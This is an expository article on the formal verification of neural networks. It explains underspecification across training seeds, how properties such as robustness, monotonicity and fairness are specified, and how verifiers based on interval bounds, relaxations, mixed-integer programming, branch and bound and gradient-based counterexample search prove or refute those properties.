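# Formal verification of properties beyond accuracy as a way to find hidden model failures

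## What can a test score miss, and what can be checked instead?

Formal verification of a neural network means trying to prove mathematically that the network's outputs satisfy a stated condition for every input in a stated set. The set might contain all images that differ from one photograph by a barely visible amount, or all flight situations in which another aircraft is distant and slow. If the condition is false, the attempt can instead produce an input that violates it. Engineers have long applied such methods to computer chips and conventional software, and since about 2017 a growing number of researchers have adapted them to neural networks. Verification can expose faults that accuracy on a test set, the usual measure of a network's quality, does not show.

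### Average and worst case

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs fit a collection of labelled examples, such as photographs paired with the name of the object in each. A network can fit those examples largely by memorising them, so developers keep some examples, called the test set, out of training. Accuracy is the share of the test set that the finished network gets right. If the test examples come from the same source as the inputs the network will receive in use, accuracy is a good estimate of how well the network will do on average.

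A test score is an average over a finite number of points. Suppose a function should return its input for numbers between 0 and 10, and the test set consists of the eleven whole numbers from 0 to 10. Both f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 3 sin(2πx) get every test point right, because the sine term is zero at every whole number. Any score computed from those points is therefore the same for both functions. Between test points, however, g swings as far as three units above and below the correct value. At x = 9.25, for example, it returns 12.25.

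Real test points do not sit on a grid, so the example makes g look better than it would in practice. But real inputs also have far more than one dimension. A 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image is a point in a 784-dimensional space, and ten thousand test images leave almost all of that space untested, even right around each image.

A model can fail on inputs very close to ones it handles correctly. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a photograph of a three-toed sloth that a classifier recognises with more than 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 in any pixel (about two of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file), the classifier labels it a race car with the same confidence. A random sample of photographs would practically never contain the altered image, so it has no effect on accuracy.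 It does have a large effect on a worst-case measure, which is either the largest error in a set of inputs or whether the set contains any error. The average matters most when mistakes are minor and independent, while the worst case matters when a single mistake is very serious or someone is deliberately looking for inputs that cause one.

### Models that score alike and behave differently

The function g is contrived, and ordinary training might not produce anything like it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) investigated whether it does. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that score about equally on held-out data but behave differently on data from elsewhere.

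Their simplest case is an epidemic model with no neural network. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows roughly exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the average time a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference, so a β of 0.3 with a D of 10 days fits them as well as a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days, since both give 0.2 a day. Yet pairs that fit equally well can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude, and the pair the fitting procedure returns depends on its starting value of D.

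No such formula shows where the freedom lies in large neural networks, so the group looked for it by experiment. They trained the same model several times, changing only something arbitrary, usually the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and other chance elements of training. They confirmed that the models scored almost equally on ordinary held-out data. Then they ran all of them on stress tests, sets of inputs that probe one kind of behaviour. They checked whether the stress-test results varied widely between models, whether the ordinary score predicted this variation, and whether it reflected systematic differences between the models or just noise.

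Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9% accuracy on the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large public image collection, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, their average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the clean images did not usefully predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Even on the clean images, two of the models disagreed on 16% of the photographs despite having nearly identical accuracy.

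All fifty networks do badly on pixelated images, so the pixelation figure reflects differences between bad and slightly less bad scores. The spread also varied by type of distortion, and was only 0.3 points for changes in brightness. But the effect remained in a larger model that had first trained on 300 million other images and coped much better with distortion overall. Its scores still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, against 0.09 on clean ones.

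D'Amour and colleagues made ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions differed only in the random start of the last training stage. The two versions they compared in detail had nearly the same calibration (the match between stated probability and actual frequency of disease) on the camera types in the training data. On a camera type absent from that data, their calibration curves diverged markedly, so the reliability of the model's probabilities at a hospital with that camera would have depended partly on the random start. Results were similar for the language model BERT. A hundred versions, fine-tuned to work out whom a pronoun refers to, all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and actual employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

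These cases differ from a better-known kind of failure. Some classifiers of skin lesions rely on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. Because the ink predicts cancer in the training data, the most accurate model has to use it, and every retraining should reproduce the defect. In the cases above, whether the defect appeared depended on the seed. Some of the equally accurate models were better than others, but the ordinary test could not show which.

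Later studies have found the same pattern, sometimes more starkly. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six training runs of a speech-recognition model that differ only in seed. On held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, a corpus of read audiobooks, their word error rates differ by at most 0.04 points. On Common Voice, which volunteers record on their own equipment, the rates differ by up to 8.57 points, and the run that does best on LibriSpeech does worst. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) uses a small task in which a model judges sequences of brackets. The model can learn either that the brackets must nest properly or only that there must be equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The sequence ")(" satisfies only the second rule. On a test set of such sequences, models that follow the nesting rule score 100% and models that follow the counting rule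 score 0%. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) shows by simulation that claiming one medical-imaging model beats another takes more evidence when variation between seeds is taken into account.

Stress tests are also finite samples, however, and they cover only the failures that somebody thought to collect. D'Amour and colleagues showed the limits of a fixed collection in theory, using a simplified type of network that they could analyse exactly. They chose a small shift of the inputs to increase one network's error. The shift roughly tripled that error but barely affected another network with the same test error. Each network was vulnerable to a different shift, which depended on random choices in training, so finding it requires a separate search for each network.

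Kohli and colleagues at DeepMind had already proposed a programme for doing so in March 2019. They defined a bug as programmers do, as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification, and divided the work into three strands. The first was adversarial testing, a deliberate search for inputs that break the specification. In their example, agents that matched human performance on average at navigating mazes failed completely on some surprisingly simple ones. Random sampling almost never turned up such mazes, while a directed search found in minutes failures that would otherwise have taken days to find. The second strand was training networks to satisfy the specification from the start, and the third was formal verification, because no amount of testing can show that a failure does not exist. The group already had methods for all three, mostly for small changes to images, but they listed writing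 the specifications among the problems still to solve.

### Writing a property down

A specification, or property, is a mathematical statement of what a model's outputs must satisfy for every input in a stated set, the input region. A convenient general form is

F(x, f(x)) ≤ 0 for all x in X

where f is the network, X is the input region, and F is a function that somebody has chosen so that it is positive exactly when something is wrong. Take the functions from the earlier example and require that the output never exceed 11. Then F(x, f(x)) is f(x) − 11, and X is the interval from 0 to 10. For f(x) = x the largest value of F is −1, so the property holds. For g, F reaches about 1.25 near x = 9.25. That x is a counterexample, a concrete input on which the specification fails, and 1.25 is the worst-case violation, the largest amount by which the function breaks the constraint anywhere in the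 region.

The form can also express combinations of conditions. F can be the larger of two conditions' functions if both conditions must hold, or the smaller if either is enough. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) uses this method, with the sign reversed, to turn any and/or combination of comparisons between outputs into a single number. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) expresses the same content as a precondition, which picks out the inputs, and a postcondition, which the outputs must meet.

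**Local robustness** is the property that the predicted class does not change for any input within a given distance of a given input. For an input x and a distance ε,

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⟹ class(f(x′)) = class(f(x)) for all x′.

A camera that reads a speed-limit sign as 30 should still read 30 when every pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. To put the requirement in the general form, let c be the class it picks at x, and let F be the highest score among the other classes minus the score of c. F stays at or below zero as long as no other class scores higher than c.

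The formula depends on two choices: the distance measure and the reference answer. Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a dashboard image of a red traffic light that a network classified as green after a single pixel was turned green. This change is tiny if distance is the number of altered pixels, but large if distance is the biggest change to any one pixel. A network could therefore pass a robustness check that uses the second distance and still make this mistake. The formula above also compares the network only with itself, so a network that is consistently wrong about a picture satisfies it. Kwiatkowska and Zhang's version replaces class(f(x)) with the true label, so a wrong answer at x itself counts as a failure.

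**Output limits** require that some output stay within bounds. For example, a network that controls a domestic boiler should never set the water temperature above 60 °C. The standard example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks take five numbers describing an encounter and score the possible advisories, with lower scores for better ones. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) gives the first ACAS Xu property, which requires that the score of "clear of conflict" not exceed 1,500 if the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away, one's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second and the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second. Here F is that score minus 1,500. The property does not restrict the two angles of the encounter, so it covers every direction from which the intruder could come.

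**Monotonicity** means that raising one input never lowers the output. A model that values flats should not lower its estimate because the flat has more floor area, everything else being equal. For input number i,

x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ, and x′ₖ = xₖ for every other k ⟹ f(x′) ≥ f(x).

The wavy function g fails because it gives 3.25 at 0.25 and −2.25 at 0.75. The clause about the other inputs is easy to forget, and Boetius and Leue's printed formula (for an output that should never rise) leaves it out. Without that clause, the condition is far too strong. Two flats with the same floor area would have to get the same value whatever their location, because each is at least as large as the other.

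**Individual fairness** requires that people who differ only in a sensitive attribute get the same decision. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, uses a bank loan: the decision should not depend on gender or ethnicity. If s stands for the sensitive attribute and n for everything else about the applicant,

s ≠ s′ and n = n′ ⟹ class(f(s, n)) = class(f(s′, n′)).

Boetius and Leue rightly call this criterion overly simplistic. A bank can satisfy it simply by withholding the attribute from the network, but the network may still infer much of the same information from a postcode.

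### One input or all of them, one run or two

These properties differ in how much of the input space they cover. Local robustness covers only the inputs close to one chosen input. Researchers usually check it around each of a few hundred or thousand test inputs and report the share for which a proof succeeded. Each proof covers infinitely many inputs, but the test inputs are still a sample, and Boetius and Leue object that the result gives no guarantee for inputs far from any known one. A global property applies to the whole input space. Monotonicity and fairness are normally global. The ACAS Xu limit is in between because it covers one large block of situations that the designers described in advance.

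The properties also differ in how many runs of the network it takes to see a violation. A single run can show that the boiler controller breaks its limit. Local robustness also needs only one run, because the class at the centre is already known. Monotonicity needs two, because a violation involves a pair of flats and neither valuation is wrong on its own. Computer scientists call a condition that relates several runs a hyperproperty. For two runs, the general form becomes F(x, x′, f(x), f(x′)) ≤ 0 for all permitted pairs of inputs.

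Robustness is harder to define for all inputs than around a single input. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, start from the obvious definition, which requires any two inputs within distance ε of each other to get the same class. Only a network that gives every input the same class can satisfy this on a continuous input space. Any other classifier has a boundary between classes, and there are always two points within ε of each other on opposite sides of it.

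Athavale and colleagues fix this by requiring the network to give both inputs the same class only when its confidence on at least one of them exceeds a threshold κ. This seems closer to what people want from a classifier, though a network whose confidence never exceeds κ also passes. Another fix, one of several that Boetius and Leue formalise, limits how much any score may change between neighbouring inputs instead of comparing classes.

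A standard trick, self-composition, reduces a two-run property to a one-run property. It runs two copies of the network side by side, one on x and the other on x′, and treats them as a single network whose input is the pair. Boetius and Leue add a small hand-built network in front, which generates exactly the permitted pairs, and another behind, which computes F. If a verifier (a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification on the whole input region) supports sufficiently general architectures, it can treat the result like any other network. The drawback is that self-composition doubles both the size of the network and the number of inputs.

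### Who supplies the specification

The function F has to come from outside the network. For ACAS Xu, it came from people who knew how the system should behave. For loans, the law sets the aim and somebody has to turn it into a formula. Physics can also supply a condition, such as the conservation of energy in a model of a moving object. So can a hierarchy of labels in which mistaking a cat for a dog is a smaller error than mistaking it for a lorry.

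Perception tasks are hard to specify formally. A specification for a pedestrian detector would require the output "pedestrian" for every image that shows a pedestrian. But X is then the set of all pixel arrays that show a pedestrian, whether in rain, at dusk, behind a pushchair or in a carnival costume, and nobody knows how to define that set mathematically. Bollig makes the same point about dogs and cats, and adds that if we could write such a definition, we would probably not need the neural network. Mangal, Nori and Orso make the more general point in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* that developers use neural networks exactly where a logical specification of correctness is unavailable.

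Engineers can still write a partial specification. For local robustness, they start with a photograph that a person has already labelled and assume only that a very small change does not alter what it shows. They can also state a precise condition on the whole vehicle, such as "The car keeps a minimum distance from every object", and work back from it to what the detector must deliver. Neither approach defines a pedestrian, and a formula can fail to capture what its author meant.

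Mangal and colleagues also question whether a property should have to hold "for all inputs". They argue that because training is itself a random process, a network is very unlikely to behave correctly on every input, and that it may be reasonable to call a network robust if it fails only on inputs that will almost never occur. They prefer to ask how probable a violation is under the distribution of real inputs. That seems right for a network that faces ordinary noise, but it fits less well where an attacker can deliberately choose improbable inputs. It also requires an estimate of the distribution, which comes from the same data as the test set and so can miss changes like the retinal model's new camera. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the probability of a rare violation by plain sampling can take an impractically large number of samples, and they suggest combining sampling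 with symbolic analysis of the network.

### Specification languages

Alberti and colleagues, who build verification software at the French research institute CEA-List, observe that published work has concentrated largely on one property, local robustness. They attribute this to the difficulty of specifying correct behaviour. A full description is usually out of reach for images and text, while robustness is well defined for any classifier and any input. Researchers have also proposed fairness constraints and robustness to meaningful transformations, but the field's focus has not shifted much.

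The tools reinforced the habit, because the first version of VNN-LIB, the usual file format for submitting problems to a verifier, suited local robustness. The annual competition of neural network verifiers also uses this format. As Alberti and colleagues reconstruct the first version, a user could specify that each input and each output lies between two fixed numbers, and that one chosen output is lower than certain others. A query could refer only to the inputs and outputs of a single network. Users therefore couldn't express monotonicity, global robustness or the comparison of an old network with its replacement unless they first merged several networks into one.

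Alberti and colleagues describe a further problem, the embedding gap, which is the difference between the property an expert has in mind and the one the verifier receives. The ACAS Xu limit of 1,500 is in the designers' units, but the network works on rescaled values. Subtracting an offset of about 7.52 and dividing by a scale of about 373.95 gives the limit the verifier checks, about 3.99. This rescaling happens outside the network, and VNN-LIB had no place to record it. If someone gets it wrong, the proof is still valid, but for a different property from the one the expert intended.

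The CAISAR platform lets the user write the property in a richer language than VNN-LIB and in the original units. It moves the parts that VNN-LIB cannot express, such as rescaling or a second copy of a network, into the network as extra operations, then sends the enlarged network to existing verifiers with a simple query.

The standard has since changed. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version on 14 December 2025, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) set out its theory. *VNN-LIB 2.0* reports that version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so different verifiers came to accept incompatible variants of it, and that users could not state whether the numbers in a query were ideal real numbers or the finite-precision numbers that computers use. In version 2.0, a query can involve several networks, several inputs and outputs, and values inside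 the network. It can declare that two networks are the same one run twice, which monotonicity and global robustness require. It can also declare that two networks share a structure but have different weights, as when a developer compares a model before and after retraining. A verifier can then reuse results about one copy for the other, which merging had prevented. Much of the criticism in the CAISAR paper therefore applies to the older version. The embedding gap is only partly closed, because a query still refers to the model file, and the user must account for any rescaling that happens outside that file.

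Being able to write a property in a specification language does not guarantee that any program can decide it. When Alberti and colleagues gave their verifiers the ACAS Xu properties in original units, PyRAT ran out of time on several that it had proved in rescaled form, because of the extra operations. The Python version of Marabou reported counterexamples to three properties that are true. Alberti and colleagues also asked whether the outputs of two networks with five inputs each always stay within 0.125 of one another. This question takes only a few lines to write in CAISAR, but every verifier they tried ran out of time on it.

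## How does a verifier prove a property or find a violation?

A verifier calculates with ranges of values because a region contains too many inputs to test one by one. It starts from the range the inputs can take, works out what each part of the network could produce from that range, and checks whether any possible output breaks the property.

Most verifiers handle networks that alternate linear steps with ReLU units. A linear step multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, plus a constant. A ReLU unit replaces a negative number with zero and leaves a positive number alone, so ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). Combinations of the two can express many functions. Bollig points out, for example, that ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) equals the larger of x₁ and x₂.

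The methods are easiest to follow on a tiny network with one input and two ReLU units:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

A person can see that y is the distance of x from zero, so "y is at most 1" is true and "y is at most 0.9" is false, with x = 1 as a counterexample. A verifier has to establish both results by calculation.

### Interval bounds

The fastest method tracks only the smallest and largest values that each number in the network could take. Here x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. In a larger network, the verifier finds the upper bound of a linear step by multiplying each positive weight by its input's upper bound and each negative weight by its input's lower bound. The method takes little more computation than running the network a couple of times.

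The bound y ≤ 2 is correct but too loose to prove that y is at most 1. The calculation does not account for the two units sharing an input, so it allows both to reach 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. It also has not produced an input at which y exceeds 1, so the property is neither proved nor disproved, and the result is "unknown".

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) note in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that intervals give the tightest possible bounds for the first linear step, where the inputs vary independently. In deeper layers the bounds can become far too loose, because any excess width in one layer's bounds widens the range that enters the next.

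### The triangle relaxation

A tighter method keeps part of the relationship between a unit's input and its output. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU is a bent line that runs flat from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (1, 1). Joining the two ends gives a triangle that contains the bent line. The verifier pretends that the unit can produce any point in this triangle. This is a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that contains all the network's true behaviours and perhaps some impossible ones. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, write it as follows for a unit with output a, whose input x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u:

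a ≥ 0, a ≥ x, a ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

A verifier doesn't need a triangle relaxation for a ReLU unit whose input cannot be negative, because the unit passes the input on unchanged, or for one whose input cannot be positive, because the unit always returns zero.

In the example, the upper edges of the two triangles are ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding them gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

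This proves the property. The intervals failed because they ignored x, whereas here the two terms in x cancel.

For a real network, a computer does this by linear programming, a fast, standard technique for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. It maximises F, the function that is positive exactly when something is wrong, over everything the triangles allow. If the maximum is zero or less, the property holds. The relaxed set includes everything the real network can do, so the real maximum cannot be higher than the computed one. The method is therefore sound, meaning that it never proves a false property. Qin and colleagues also built relaxations for properties that are not linear in the network's outputs.

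When the maximum is above zero, the input that the linear program returns may or may not violate the property. For the property "y is at most 0.9", the program finds that y could reach 1, and it might return x = 0 as the input, with each unit returning 0.5. Both triangles allow those values, but the real network returns 0 at x = 0, so this is a false alarm. If the program returns x = 1 instead, the violation is real, because the network does return 1 there. A verifier can tell the two cases apart by running the network on the suggested input.

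The triangles can also be too loose to prove a true property. Changing the plus sign to a minus gives z = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which always equals x. The output therefore never exceeds the input, and F = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x is zero everywhere. But at x = 0 the triangles allow ReLU(x) to be 0.5 while ReLU(−x) is 0, so the linear program's maximum is 0.5 and the result is "unknown".

### Exact encoding

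The looseness comes from the inside of the triangle, where no real unit can be. Tjeng and colleagues remove it by adding a switch s to each unit, a variable that can only be 0 or 1:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ x, a ≤ u·s, a ≤ x − l(1 − s).

With l = −1 and u = 1, the last two constraints are a ≤ s and a ≤ x + 1 − s. If s = 1, a must equal x, and if s = 0, a must be 0, so the constraints now describe exactly the bent line. If s can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe the triangle again, because adding a ≤ s to a ≤ x + 1 − s gives 2a ≤ x + 1, which is the triangle's upper edge.

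Linear constraints with some whole-number variables form a mixed-integer program, and commercial solvers for such programs are mature. The example has two switches, so there are four combinations. If the switches are set differently, one unit is active and y can reach 1, while if they are set alike, x and y must both be 0. The exact maximum is therefore 1, which proves "y is at most 1" and disproves "y is at most 0.9". The solver also returns the input where the maximum occurs. The method is complete as well as sound, so given enough time, it always ends in a proof or a counterexample.

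That time can be very long, since every switch doubles the number of combinations. A solver might avoid most of them, but the problem is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve a large class of famously difficult problems. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues) credits the NP-hardness proof for ReLU networks to Katz and colleagues (2017).

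A ReLU network can encode a logical puzzle. Let A, B and C be inputs between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − A − (1 − B) − C) is 1 if the clause "A or not B or C" is true and 0 if it is false. A network can add up many such clauses and subtract A − ReLU(2A − 1) for each input A, a penalty that is zero only when A is exactly 0 or 1. The output then reaches the number of clauses only if some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. Deciding whether such a puzzle has a solution is a standard hard problem, and a verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output reaches that number would also solve this problem quickly.

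NP-hardness describes the worst case, and individual networks can be much easier to verify. Many units have inputs that stay positive, or stay negative, throughout the input region, and these units need no switch. Tjeng and colleagues checked a classifier of handwritten digits with 4,804 ReLU units, allowing each pixel to change by up to a tenth of the range from black to white. On average, only 121 units per image had inputs that could take either sign. That still leaves about 10³⁶ combinations in principle, but for more than 95% of the images the solver finished without branching on any switch, in an average of 3.5 seconds per image. Another network with the same architecture had 546 units whose inputs could take either sign, and took 136 seconds.

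Tight bounds therefore matter even for an exact method. Tjeng and colleagues compute intervals first and use slower linear programs only for units whose sign is still undetermined. When they replaced l and u with a single symmetric bound, the average time for the easier network rose from 3.5 seconds to more than 75 minutes. Verifiers still either approximate the answer or do the extra computation that completeness requires, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

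### Branch and bound

Branch and bound gets exact answers from fast bounds by splitting the problem only where the bounds are too loose. In the example, intervals over the whole region gave y ≤ 2. Splitting the region at x = 0 tightens this bound. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is always 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so y is at most 1. The other half is a mirror image, so the same bound holds there. The two halves cover every input, so interval arithmetic alone proves the property. The same split also settles the property with the minus sign, which could not be settled with the triangles, because each ReLU is linear within each half.

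*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general procedure. The verifier keeps a list of subproblems, starting with just the original problem. It takes one from the list and computes a bound. If the bound proves the property there, that subproblem is finished. Otherwise, the verifier picks a ReLU unit whose input could be positive or negative and adds a new subproblem to the list for each case. When the list is empty, the property holds on the whole region. The process must end because a network has finitely many units, and once all their signs are fixed, the network is linear and the bound is exact. In the worst case, though, the number of subproblems doubles with every unit.

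*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) works through a small example that ends in a violation rather than a proof. The network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and its output should never fall below −2.5. The first bound allows the output to fall as much as 2.1 below that limit, but running the network on the suggested input shows that this input doesn't break the limit, so it is a false alarm. Splitting the problem gives two subproblems, both with false alarms, and splitting those gives four. The bounds prove the property in two of the four and raise another false alarm in the third. In the fourth, the suggested input does break the limit, and the verifier can stop because one counterexample is enough to disprove the property.

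The best-known tool of this type is **alpha-beta-CROWN**, which won the annual verification competition in 2021, 2022 and 2023, as Bosman and colleagues note. It encloses each undecided unit between two straight lines and passes these lines through the network with matrix operations. These run well on graphics processors and are faster than solving a linear program for every subproblem. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line can have any slope α between 0 and 1, and the tool adjusts the slopes to tighten the final bound.

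The property with the minus sign shows what the adjustment achieves. Using (x + 1)/2 as the upper line for ReLU(x) and −αx as the lower line for ReLU(−x) gives

F ≤ (x + 1)/2 + αx − x = 1/2 + (α − 1/2)x.

The largest value of the right-hand side is 1 when α = 0 or α = 1, and 0.5 when α = 1/2, which matches the linear program's bound. No choice of α reduces it to 0, so the tool still has to split. The β in the tool's name stands for another set of adjustable numbers, used to include the sign conditions from the splits in the bound.

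Ren and colleagues recorded alpha-beta-CROWN's search trees on five image classifiers. The trees ranged from 163 subproblems for one network to 2,535 for another. On four of the networks, the bound never got worse from one split to the next on at least 97% of the paths through the tree. On the fifth, the figure was 72%. The bound can get worse because the tool chooses new slopes after each split. Since the bounds mostly improve steadily, Ren and colleagues split several units at once and skipped the steps in between, which cut the average running time by 17% to 30%.

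A complete verifier with a time limit also returns "unknown" for any check it has not finished, though it can still report how close it got. *E-Globe* (2026) treats verification as a search for the true worst case between a lower and an upper limit, and guarantees that the answer lies within a chosen gap.

### Searching for a counterexample

It is often quicker to look for a violation directly. The usual method starts at some input in the region and repeatedly moves a small step in the direction in which F rises fastest. If a step leaves the region, the method moves the point back to the nearest permitted input. Qin and colleagues write one step as

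x ← Proj(x + η · dF/dx),

where η is the step size and Proj is the move back into the region. This is projected gradient ascent. In the literature on attacks it usually goes by the name PGD, for projected gradient descent, because the same procedure can be written as a descent on −F.

Suppose a search for a violation of the property "y is at most 0.9" starts at x = 0.3 and uses steps of 0.25. The slope of y is 1 for positive x, so the search moves to 0.55, 0.8 and 1.05, and the projection brings the last point back to 1. The input x = 1 is a counterexample because it gives y = 1. Anyone can check this by running the network at x = 1, without having to trust the search.

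A search that finds no violation is much harder to interpret. Suppose the region runs from −0.5 to 1. From any negative starting point, the search follows the slope to x = −0.5, where y is only 0.5 and every permitted step makes y smaller. The search stops there even though x = 1 breaks the property. One random start in three fails this way. Ten independent starts would all fail only about once in 59,000 attempts, so repeating the search works well here. But in an image with hundreds of pixels, the starting points that lead to a violation may make up a tiny fraction of the region, and nobody knows that fraction in advance.

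### Two bounds on the true share

Qin and colleagues define two summary figures for checks around a set of test inputs. The verification bound is the share of test inputs around which the verifier proved the property. The adversarial bound is the share around which the search found no counterexample. The true share of inputs around which the property holds lies between them:

verification bound ≤ true share ≤ adversarial bound.

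In an example from its software documentation, MathWorks reports 493 of 500 inputs as verified, 2 as violated and 5 as unproven. The share of these inputs that satisfy the property is therefore between 98.6% and 99.6%, depending on how many of the 5 unproven inputs satisfy it.

The verifier found neither a proof nor a violation for the five unproven inputs, so they don't count as model failures, and the property may well hold around all of them. Readers can easily mistake such inputs for failures when a report gives only the verification bound. Sidibomma and Samavi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, stress that loose approximations make a network look less robust than it is, and that one verifier may certify an input that another cannot.

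Tjeng and colleagues could measure both errors because, on some networks, their solver reached a definite answer for every test image. The table covers four digit classifiers with the same architecture, each trained and tested for a different size of change. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The verification bounds come from an earlier relaxation-based method, and the adversarial bounds come from PGD.

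| Largest change to a pixel | Verification bound | True share | Adversarial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% |
| 0.2 | 82.50% | 89.32% | 90.46% |
| 0.3 | 64.97% | 74.21% | 77.30% |
| 0.4 | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% |

In the last row, 13.5% of the images were robust although the earlier method could not prove it, and 9.8% had a counterexample that PGD did not find. These networks had even been trained to suit the relaxation. On small networks with ordinary training, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best available relaxation could guarantee less than half of the change that the network tolerated. So if one model has a higher verification bound than another, it may be more robust, or it may only be easier to verify. The adversarial bound helps to decide which. If it is close to the verification bound, the verifier's looseness can explain little of the difference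 between the models.

### From yes or no to a number

A verifier checks whether y stays below a given limit. It is often more useful to know how large y can get, which a binary search can find by repeating the check with different limits. In the example, intervals show that the maximum of y is between 0 and 2. The first check proves that y is at most 1, so the maximum is between 0 and 1. The second check shows that y can exceed 0.5, so the maximum is between 0.5 and 1. Each check halves the remaining range, and ten checks narrow it to about 0.002. Counterexamples can speed this up. If the second check returns the counterexample x = 1, where y = 1, the maximum must be exactly 1 and the search can stop.

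With an exact encoding, the solver can also maximise the violation directly. Early work on neural networks for power grids did this to find the largest breach of an operating limit, according to *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025).

The same search can vary the size of the region instead of the limit on the output. Bosman and colleagues looked for the critical ε of an image, the largest change per pixel at which the classifier provably still gives the right answer. Binary search works because a network that tolerates changes of 0.005 also tolerates changes of 0.003, and a counterexample within 0.003 is also within 0.005. They searched among 200 values of ε between 0.001 and 0.399, which should take at most eight verifier queries if every query returns an answer. The search took almost 13 queries on average and nearly three hours of computing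 per image, because some queries reached the one-hour time limit or ran out of memory.

If the verifier proves robustness at 0.003, runs out of time at 0.005 and finds a counterexample at 0.007, the critical value could be anywhere between 0.003 and 0.007. In such cases, Bosman and colleagues use the lower figure. They needed to do this in only 61 of 2,301 cases on their twelve small digit classifiers, but they found that complete verification required too much computation to give dependable figures for convolutional networks on colour photographs and traffic signs.

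If no complete verifier is fast enough, attacks and relaxations can bound the size of the smallest harmful change from above and below. A successful attack gives an upper bound, and a proof that no change up to a certain size is harmful gives a lower bound. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) runs a binary search with PGD to find the upper bound and another with linear programs to find the lower bound. The tightest linear programs were so slow that the experiment covered only ten images from each dataset.

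### When does a proof add anything?

Proofs are expensive, and there are two cheaper ways of looking for trouble: testing random inputs from the region, and attacking the model.

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 inputs at random from a region and the network handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this happening would be (1 − p)^10,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the network fails on less than 0.03% of the inputs in the region. This works for a network of any size and needs no knowledge of its weights. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses the same idea to estimate the adversarial density, the share of a region on which the network fails. Its method gave answers for large networks within an hour, including some cases where ordinary verifiers had reached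 no conclusion. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) objects that a yes-or-no certificate gives little information about how robust a network is. A binary search partly answers this objection by finding the distance to the nearest failure, but it does not show how common failures are beyond that distance.

But the failure rate doesn't measure how bad the worst input is. In the example, the property "y is at most 0.9999" is false for only one value of x in 10,000, so a test with 10,000 random values has a 37% chance of missing every violation. When a network has more inputs, violations can be far rarer. If a network failed only when all 784 pixels of a small image were in the upper half of their permitted range, a random draw would have a probability of about 10⁻²³⁶ of hitting a failure. An attacker who followed the slope might well find one in a few steps,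 because the slope can show which way to move every pixel at once.

Some newer methods use sampling within the verifier. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses sampled values to tighten the bounds on values inside the network. This gives a statistical guarantee that, with high probability, at most a small fraction of inputs produce values outside the bounds.

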